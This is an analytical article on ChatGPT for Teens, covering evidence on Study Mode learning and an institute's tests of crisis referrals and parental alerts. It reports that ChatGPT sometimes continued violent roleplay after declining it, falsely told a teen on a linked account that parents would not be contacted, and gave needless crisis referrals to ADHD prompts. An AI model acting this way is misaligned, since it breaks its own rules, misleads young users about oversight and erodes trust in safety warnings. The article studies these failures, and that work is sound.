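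This is the strongest evidence here for preferring Study Mode to ordinary answers, because it involved teenagers and compared both kinds of chatbot. It suggests that guidance can prevent the harm from copying answers, but not that students learn more with guidance than from a textbook, even if they do much better during practice. Models have improved greatly since 2023, so a current tutor might do better. But GPT Tutor withheld the answers, whereas a teen in Study Mode can often get them with one tap.

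### What students remember later

Fewer studies have tested students long after they used a chatbot. *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, as reported by Aigazine, compared 120 undergraduates who studied either with ChatGPT or by traditional methods. On a surprise test 45 days later, the ChatGPT group scored about 11 percentage points lower. These students used ChatGPT as a general study aid, so the result is a warning about ordinary use but does not test Study Mode.

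Teaching students how to use AI may not raise their scores either. *Does AI Change How Students Learn?*, by an economics instructor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst writing as rojasc, describes a semester-long comparison of two sections of the same course. The instructor taught both but let only the afternoon section use AI, trained those students to use it, and required them to disclose when they did. According to Particle.news' *AI in Class Changed How Students Learn, Not How They Score*, students with AI were more engaged and confident but did no better on supervised paper exams. There was only one class in each condition, and the researchers deliberately gave AI to the section that historically did worse, so differences between the classes could have hidden a modest effect.

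Good work produced with ChatGPT is weaker evidence of learning. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) describes a trial with Bocconi University involving 1,053 first-year students, in which those who could use ChatGPT while developing proposals produced better and more coherent work. The trial did not test what these students could do without the tool. In the Turkish trial, students given GPT Base did better than students without access while they were using it, but worse once it was taken away.

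FutureEd, an education think tank, notes that carefully designed AI tutors have raised achievement in controlled experiments by asking questions and withholding answers until students have reasoned through a problem. Rismanchian, a researcher, told FutureEd that if students generally used AI this way, they should spend longer on each problem. Data from ALEKS, an online math program, show them spending less time. A tutor can therefore work well in an experiment but make little difference in everyday use, where students are free to ask for the answer.

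We could learn much more about teenagers from a trial in Estonia, where OpenAI is studying its measurement suite with nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18 over several months. Estonia's national program also has a learning app that asks students questions instead of giving them answers. Apolitical's *AI Leap* reports that 7,700 students had activated accounts by March 2026, about two months after the app's national release, and that just under half of them used it each week. If all 20,000 students in the trial could use the app, fewer than one in five used it weekly. Students who tested the app beforehand liked the questions, but the program had no results on learning yet and expected them later in 2026.

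There is a reasonable case that guided help is better for learning than ready-made answers, but none of these trials tested whether teenagers who use Study Mode remember more several weeks later. OpenAI has started a research program, the Learning Lab, to study questions like this. SCALE Initiative's *OpenAI launches Learning Lab to build evidence base for AI in education* quotes the company as saying that some of them "may take years to answer well".

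### What a principal and a student thought

Two early users of the teen version liked its teaching but differed on how much it would help. Laura Yeager, an elementary school principal in Oklahoma, tested it for *A Principal and a Student Reviewed the New ChatGPT for Teens* (Weldon, 2026) by asking for a study guide to *Of Mice and Men*. ChatGPT asked Yeager to think about the relationships between the characters and the meaning of certain events, rather than writing the guide itself. Yeager thought this could greatly benefit highly motivated students and those with nobody at home to help.

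But Yeager would not use it in a classroom, and expected that teens who wanted to plagiarize would find a way. Yeager thought students needed to hear a teacher work through a difficult idea aloud, and to learn that they could do hard things without a computer.

Annie, an 11th grader in Alabama, used Study Mode to learn Spanish, which nobody in the family speaks. It started with basic verb conjugations to find Annie's level, then moved on to harder material with practice problems. Annie liked its encouraging tone, which made mistakes less frightening. Both reviewers were interested enough to try the product carefully, so their experience may not generalize to a student who wants to finish an essay quickly.

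Annie also noticed that ChatGPT sometimes stopped teaching in the requested way as a conversation grew longer, and its replies became shorter. OpenAI has described a similar weakness in its safety training over long conversations. Study Mode also depends on the model continuing to follow instructions, so it could have the same problem during a long revision session.

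## Whether the safeguards work when a teen is in danger

Even one short conversation with ChatGPT can be dangerous for a teen in crisis, so low average daily use doesn't show that the product is safe. The teen's safety depends on how ChatGPT replies and whether an adult finds out in time.

Outsiders have to test the safeguards to learn whether they work when a teen is in danger. The child safety experts interviewed for Engadget's August article *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* disagreed about how promising the teen mode was, but all wanted extensive independent testing before anyone recommended it. The most detailed test so far is the Youth AI Safety Institute's October assessment, which covered crisis support and parental alerts as well as age prediction, break reminders and homework.

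### How the Institute tested crisis support

The testers ran their prompts on teen accounts between 13 July and 17 August 2026, before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens. They repeated them on similar accounts between 25 August and 28 September. They ran about half of the more than 4,000 prompts in each period.

The set included 390 different mental-health prompts. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided that 201 of them called for a crisis referral, meaning a hotline, a specific kind of professional or a general medical resource. They made this decision before the test, so ChatGPT's replies could not influence it. Testers then recorded whether each reply contained a referral and whether it encouraged the teen to talk to a trusted adult. A panel of clinicians separately judged the quality of the replies.

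The Youth AI Safety Institute required ChatGPT to make a referral at least 95% of the time for the most serious harms, such as suicide, psychosis and eating disorders. Its *How we conduct AI risk assessments* explains that the Institute doesn't expect perfection from AI, but sets a high standard where a miss could be fatal.

### Fewer hotlines, more advice to tell an adult

The table shows how ChatGPT replied to the 201 prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent, as reported by the Youth AI Safety Institute.

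| What the reply included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Any of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent wording, such as "right now" or "call 911" | 88% | 78% |

Overall referrals fell by about six replies out of 201, which could easily be chance. Replies that mentioned a hotline fell by about 20, and replies that recommended a trusted adult rose by about 14. Both of those changes are harder to attribute to chance.

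The Institute's headline result is that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals after the launch. Most of the replies that missed a referral still encouraged the teen to tell someone. Since 94% of all replies recommended a trusted adult, at most 6%, or about 12 replies, lacked both that advice and a referral, compared with at most 13% before the launch.

Telling a teen to talk to an adult is good advice, because a parent or teacher can stay with them and take them to a doctor. That advice is much less useful at 2 a.m. to a teen who is afraid of their parents, but 988, the US crisis line, is open all night. A good reply would usually suggest both.

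The overall percentages also hide large differences between topics.

| Topic | Replies naming a hotline before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
| Psychosis | 64% | 32% |
| Depression | 63% | 3% |
| Mood | 44% | 0% |
| Mania | 25% | 0% |
| Substance use | 4% | 58% |
| Eating disorders | 0% | 0% |

The number of prompts varied by topic, so some of these percentages may come from only a few replies. It is still worrying that hotlines nearly disappeared from replies about depression, because a depressed teen may not mention suicide until much later.

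For suicide and self-harm, ChatGPT made some kind of referral in 88% of replies both before and after the teen mode launched, below the 95% standard. For eating disorders, the referral rate rose from 78% to 83% after the launch, still below the standard.

More referrals aren't always better. ChatGPT gave a crisis referral in response to 27 of the 30 prompts about ADHD, though the psychiatrists judged that none of them needed one. As the Institute points out, a teen who keeps getting unnecessary referrals may have stopped reading them by the time one matters. Scoring every reply separately can also be too strict, since it may be reasonable for ChatGPT to answer a follow-up question without repeating a hotline number it gave a minute earlier.

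### What ChatGPT told teens in crisis

The Institute's clinicians judged much of what ChatGPT wrote after the launch to be clinically sound, and in some areas better than before. In a conversation about an eating disorder, it refused to help with dangerous weight loss, recognized signs of physical danger, and repeatedly told the teen to speak to a parent and see a pediatrician.

ChatGPT also generally avoided giving teens dangerous instructions. In the tests, it did not directly help with suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, and it refused every request for romantic or sexual roleplay. In 2025, researchers from another watchdog group posed as 13-year-olds and got detailed plans for risky behavior from ChatGPT. The two groups used different tests, so their results don't show exactly how much ChatGPT has improved, but the recent failures were mostly less dangerous because ChatGPT more often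 failed to send teens to someone who could help than helped them hurt themselves.

Some changes after the launch probably made its replies less useful in an emergency:

- Almost every reply to the 201 crisis prompts had contained a question before the launch, often to check whether the teen was physically safe. Afterwards, only 13% did.
- Replies were about half as long but harder to read. On the matched mental-health prompts, the average reading level rose from about eighth grade to nearly tenth, partly because of medical vocabulary. That is difficult for many 13-year-olds, especially frightened ones.

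Asking questions matters because a teen who feels hopeless needs a different response from one who is already injured. A chatbot that doesn't ask may give sensible general advice to a teen who needs an ambulance.

ChatGPT also displayed ill-timed requests for feedback, separate from its replies. While a tester was describing hearing voices after days without sleep, it interrupted with a prompt to choose the better of two answers. In another conversation, about disordered eating, it displayed a request for an App Store rating. OpenAI could presumably turn off these requests when its systems detect a crisis, without changing the model.

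ChatGPT was less consistent about other limits. It sometimes declined a violent roleplay and then immediately continued it, although OpenAI's rules for under-18s prohibit first-person violent roleplay even when it isn't graphic. When one tester described psychotic symptoms and then retracted the description, ChatGPT deleted it from its memory but still recommended talking to an adult.

ChatGPT reliably suggested a trusted adult when testers described a threat from someone else, such as a stranger online, but rarely did when they described a crush on ChatGPT or friends' worries about how much they used it. It turned down romance but offered to keep chatting. For a lonely teen, that response is kinder than a flat refusal, but it misses a chance to involve someone who could help.

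### No parental alerts from new accounts

Parental alerts are meant to bring in an adult even if the teen doesn't follow ChatGPT's advice. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), software looks for signs that a teen may be thinking about self-harm, and a small, trained team reviews the case before OpenAI contacts the parent. The company accepted that some alerts would be false alarms, but thought that was better than staying silent.

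The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT's alerts to parents with more than a dozen new free accounts, each linked to a parent account. Testers played four teenagers in crisis. Two had eating disorders, one was suicidal and one was self-harming. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and all included explicit disclosures. OpenAI's target is to send an alert within an hour, but none of the parent accounts received one at all.

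The testers got four alerts in their wider mental-health tests:

| Period | Prompts that called for a crisis referral | Alerts | Time until the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 541 | 2 | Three hours and three days after the first crisis-level disclosure |
| After launch | 251 | 2 | Within an hour of testing on the topic |

These totals include repeated prompts, and OpenAI wouldn't need to contact a parent after every message. A teen may also need a referral without being in immediate danger, so a low number of alerts per prompt isn't necessarily a failure. But three days is far too long for an alert about suicide. The two alerts after the launch came much faster, though two are too few to show how fast alerts usually are.

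The accounts that produced alerts had been used to discuss sensitive topics for weeks, according to the Institute. It concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's history rather than the severity of a single conversation. If so, they would often miss a teen who had used ChatGPT only for homework and then mentioned suicide for the first time.

The dates in the assessment make this explanation less convincing. The self-harm alert after the launch came in a test on 28 August, three days after the second round of testing began, so the account couldn't have had weeks of history unless testers had been using it earlier. One of the alerts before the launch came three hours after the first crisis-level disclosure, which also suggests that alerts don't always require a long history of such disclosures.

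The accounts that produced alerts also had paid subscriptions and had probably been linked for longer, while the new accounts were free. Any of these differences could matter. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) offers some indirect support for the Institute's theory, since it describes a safeguard that combines safety signals across conversations. But OpenAI describes the safeguard as a way to improve the model's responses and doesn't connect it to parental alerts.

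Human judgment may also explain some of the missing alerts. In one scenario, the teen lived with an abusive father, and a reviewer might reasonably have hesitated to contact him because doing so could have made the situation worse. This concern wouldn't explain the missing alerts in the other three scenarios.

Even when an alert arrives, it may be hard to act on. Neither alert after the launch gave the time of the conversation, so a parent couldn't tell whether the child had written the message five minutes earlier or the previous night. Teens can also get the wrong idea about their privacy. On one linked account, ChatGPT told a tester that it wouldn't contact parents, even though alerts were on. The alerts come from OpenAI rather than the chatbot, but few 16-year-olds would notice the distinction.

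Alerts can't reach parents who haven't linked accounts. When the teen mode launched, Torney and Radesky asked how many families had. Low uptake could matter more than any flaw in detection. In a hypothetical case where one in ten families had linked accounts and OpenAI caught 80% of serious cases among them, parents would hear about only 8% of all cases.

### The dispute over newly linked accounts

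OpenAI mainly objects that the Institute tested alerts too early. After reviewing a draft, it told the Institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. In a statement reported by ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), OpenAI said that "the bulk" of the testing might have ended before parental controls were fully active.

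This is a serious objection. If a tester linked two accounts and immediately started an hour-long conversation, the test would have ended about two hours before an alert was possible, so the result would not measure how well OpenAI detects a crisis.

But the Youth AI Safety Institute checked its accounts and found that testers had linked some for less than three hours and others for more. None produced an alert, so the waiting time can't explain every case. The Institute doesn't say how many accounts were in each group, so it's hard to judge how strong this reply is. If half of such conversations normally triggered an alert and only two accounts had been linked for more than three hours, the chance of seeing no alerts would be 25%. With five accounts, it would be about 3%.

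OpenAI could help settle the matter by checking the test accounts against its records and publishing how many had active alerts, how many conversations its software flagged, and what the reviewers decided. In its public statement, OpenAI says only that most of the tests "may have" come too early.

A new test could separate the two explanations. Testers could link 40 accounts and wait a week before doing anything that should trigger an alert. During that week, they would discuss sensitive topics on half of the accounts and ask only about homework on the rest. They would then have the same crisis conversation on all 40. If alerts came from both groups, the three-hour wait would be a good explanation for the original result. If alerts came only from the accounts with a sensitive history, the Institute's explanation would be much stronger. OpenAI would have to agree to the test, because fake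 emergencies could distract its reviewers from real ones.

Even if OpenAI is right about the waiting time, parents had little way of knowing about it. Around the beginning of August, OpenAI's help page *Parental controls in ChatGPT* said that alerts were on by default when accounts were linked, but it didn't mention a delay. A worried parent who linked accounts one evening could have gone to bed believing that OpenAI would alert them, when it couldn't yet do so.

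### Why OpenAI sees more hotlines

OpenAI also disputes the finding on hotlines, saying its larger-scale data show an increase in hotline resources displayed to under-18s over the same period (Fried, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says*).

Both findings could be true. Suppose 1,000 teens had conversations that called for a hotline in July, and ChatGPT named one in 33% of them, or 330 times. If 2,000 teens had such conversations in September, when they were back at school, and ChatGPT named a hotline in 23% of them, it would have done so 460 times. Hotline displays would have risen by 39% even though each teen was less likely to see one.

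Displays could also have risen because of conversations about drugs, where the Institute found a large improvement, or because of unnecessary referrals like those for ADHD. The Institute repeated the same prompts, so its tests are better evidence of how ChatGPT's response to a given message changed. But testers' prompts may not match the mix of problems that teens bring to ChatGPT, so OpenAI's data would be better evidence of what real teens see if the company published the share of crisis conversations that included a hotline.

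### Changes to ChatGPT during the tests

The Institute's comparison can't show whether the teen mode caused the changes, because OpenAI updated the underlying models during the same months. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for its August models, OpenAI replaced the standard ChatGPT models on 6 August. That was 12 days before the teen mode launched and during the Institute's first testing period. OpenAI then released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, in the middle of the second period.

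The August models alone might explain some of what the Institute found. On HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's replies were about 21% shorter than those of an earlier ChatGPT model. If the August models also shortened ChatGPT's replies to teens, those replies may have left out hotlines and follow-up questions as a result.

The testers may not all have used the same version of ChatGPT. During a crisis conversation, ChatGPT asked a tester to choose between two answers, which shows that OpenAI was running experiments on at least one test account.

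These uncertainties matter a lot for judging whether the teen mode made ChatGPT worse, but less for a parent deciding whether a teen should use it, because the tests after the launch show how the product behaved, whatever the cause. However, OpenAI changes its models so often that the September results may already be out of date.

The Youth AI Safety Institute acknowledges other limits. None of the tests used voice mode, which some teens may prefer for personal conversations. Adults wrote the messages, and a real teen might be vaguer, drop hints over several days, or stop replying when ChatGPT suggests a hotline. The Institute also didn't calculate how often its raters agreed. This matters little for the hotline figures, because it is easy to check whether a reply mentions a hotline, but it matters more for judgments about clinical quality.

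### OpenAI's own tests for under-18s

OpenAI published its first safety tests for under-18s in the August system card. OpenAI used difficult examples based on real conversations and scored how well each model followed the company's rules for teens. The scores don't show how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.

| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.7% | 98.7% |
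| Sexual content | 96.2% | 97.1% |
| Emotional reliance | 93.7% | 92.1% |
| Gore | 83.2% | 87.2% |
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous activities | 72.5% | 86.5% |
| Eating disorders | 63.5% | 80.8% |

The August model did worst on eating disorders, where it still broke the rules in almost one in five of these difficult cases. OpenAI reported no statistically significant differences from the GPT-5.5 models, despite a rise of 17 percentage points in this category. A rise that large would normally be significant with more than about 50 independent cases per model, so the test set may be small.

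OpenAI's self-harm score of nearly 99% and the Institute's finding that ChatGPT missed about one in eight referrals on suicide and self-harm can both be true, because OpenAI measured whether replies broke its safety rules, while the Institute measured whether they pointed to outside help. If ChatGPT refuses to describe a method of self-harm and offers sympathy but doesn't mention a doctor or hotline, its reply could pass OpenAI's test and fail the Institute's. OpenAI and the Institute largely agree on whether ChatGPT gives teens dangerous instructions.

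The same system card reports a less reassuring result from simulated long conversations about self-harm, with users of no particular age. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the rules in 90.1% of its replies, down from 96.7% for the June model, so the share of replies that broke them tripled. OpenAI called the decline statistically significant, but said it saw no increase in bad responses when it tried the model with real users. It released the model and said it would investigate the difference.

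GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly higher than the June model on the under-18 test but clearly lower in long conversations, so a single score for self-harm isn't enough. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing a result that made its new model look worse.

In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six under-18 categories, with the largest gains on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. OpenAI tested Astra with its under-18 protections in place, so the result is more relevant to teens. But the tests still measure whether replies are appropriate, not whether an alert reaches a parent. OpenAI could fill that gap by publishing the share of serious cases that lead to an alert and how long alerts take.

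### What "Unacceptable Risk" means

The Youth AI Safety Institute's rating of ChatGPT reflects how severe and how likely each harm is, not how many teens are harmed. A severe harm gets a "High" rating even if it is unlikely, and an "Unacceptable" one if it is any more likely than that. Good results elsewhere can't offset this, so a chatbot could help millions of students and still get the worst rating because it sometimes fails a suicidal teen.

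That is a defensible way to judge a product for children, but it makes the rating a poor guide to whether ChatGPT is worse than the alternatives. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (November 2025) gave the same rating to the use of several leading chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, for teen mental health. Teens who lost access to ChatGPT could be less safe if they moved to a chatbot with weaker protections, as OpenAI warns, but they would probably be safer if they talked to a parent or counselor instead.

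The rating also doesn't show that ChatGPT became more dangerous in a year. Common Sense Media rated it "High Risk" overall in October 2025, but the Youth AI Safety Institute has since expanded its tests and combined the general and mental-health assessments. The Institute cautions against using the two ratings to measure change.

### The Institute's links to OpenAI

Common Sense Media takes money from OpenAI and other technology companies whose products it evaluates, according to ABC News. The Youth AI Safety Institute discloses its industry funding and says it has complete editorial independence. OpenAI had no say over the findings or rating.

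A year before this criticism, Common Sense Media had advised on the same system and cautiously welcomed it. When OpenAI introduced parental controls in 2025, it said the group had helped inform its approach. It also quoted Robbie Torney, who led the group's AI programs, calling the controls "a good starting point" but only one part of keeping teens safe.

Funding from OpenAI would give the Institute a reason to be lenient, so it is unlikely to explain the harsh rating. Funding from OpenAI's competitors could give it a reason to be harsh, and an advocacy group may get more attention for alarming results than for reassuring ones. There is no evidence that either influenced the assessment, and the Institute published some results that favored OpenAI, such as the improvement in advice to tell a trusted adult. If a group without industry funding repeated the tests, that would be more useful than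 guessing at motives.

### Changes since October

OpenAI has since made the limits of its alerts clearer. By late November, its updated help page, *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, warned that alerts might not work for "up to a few hours" after accounts were linked. It also said that the alerts are not real-time monitoring and may not identify every concern.

OpenAI was also rolling out parent notices for when ChatGPT ends a conversation or temporarily suspends a teen's account over serious concerns about violence. But the page's list of what an alert may include still omits the time of the conversation, which the Institute had asked OpenAI to add.

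Tom Siegel, who runs the Institute, said in KQED's *ChatGPT for Teens Has Special Safeguards* (2026) that his organization was recommending teens not use ChatGPT for now. Parents who allow it anyway should link accounts well before they expect to need an alert, and shouldn't assume their child is fine because they haven't received one. If a teen may be in immediate danger, OpenAI advises contacting local emergency services.
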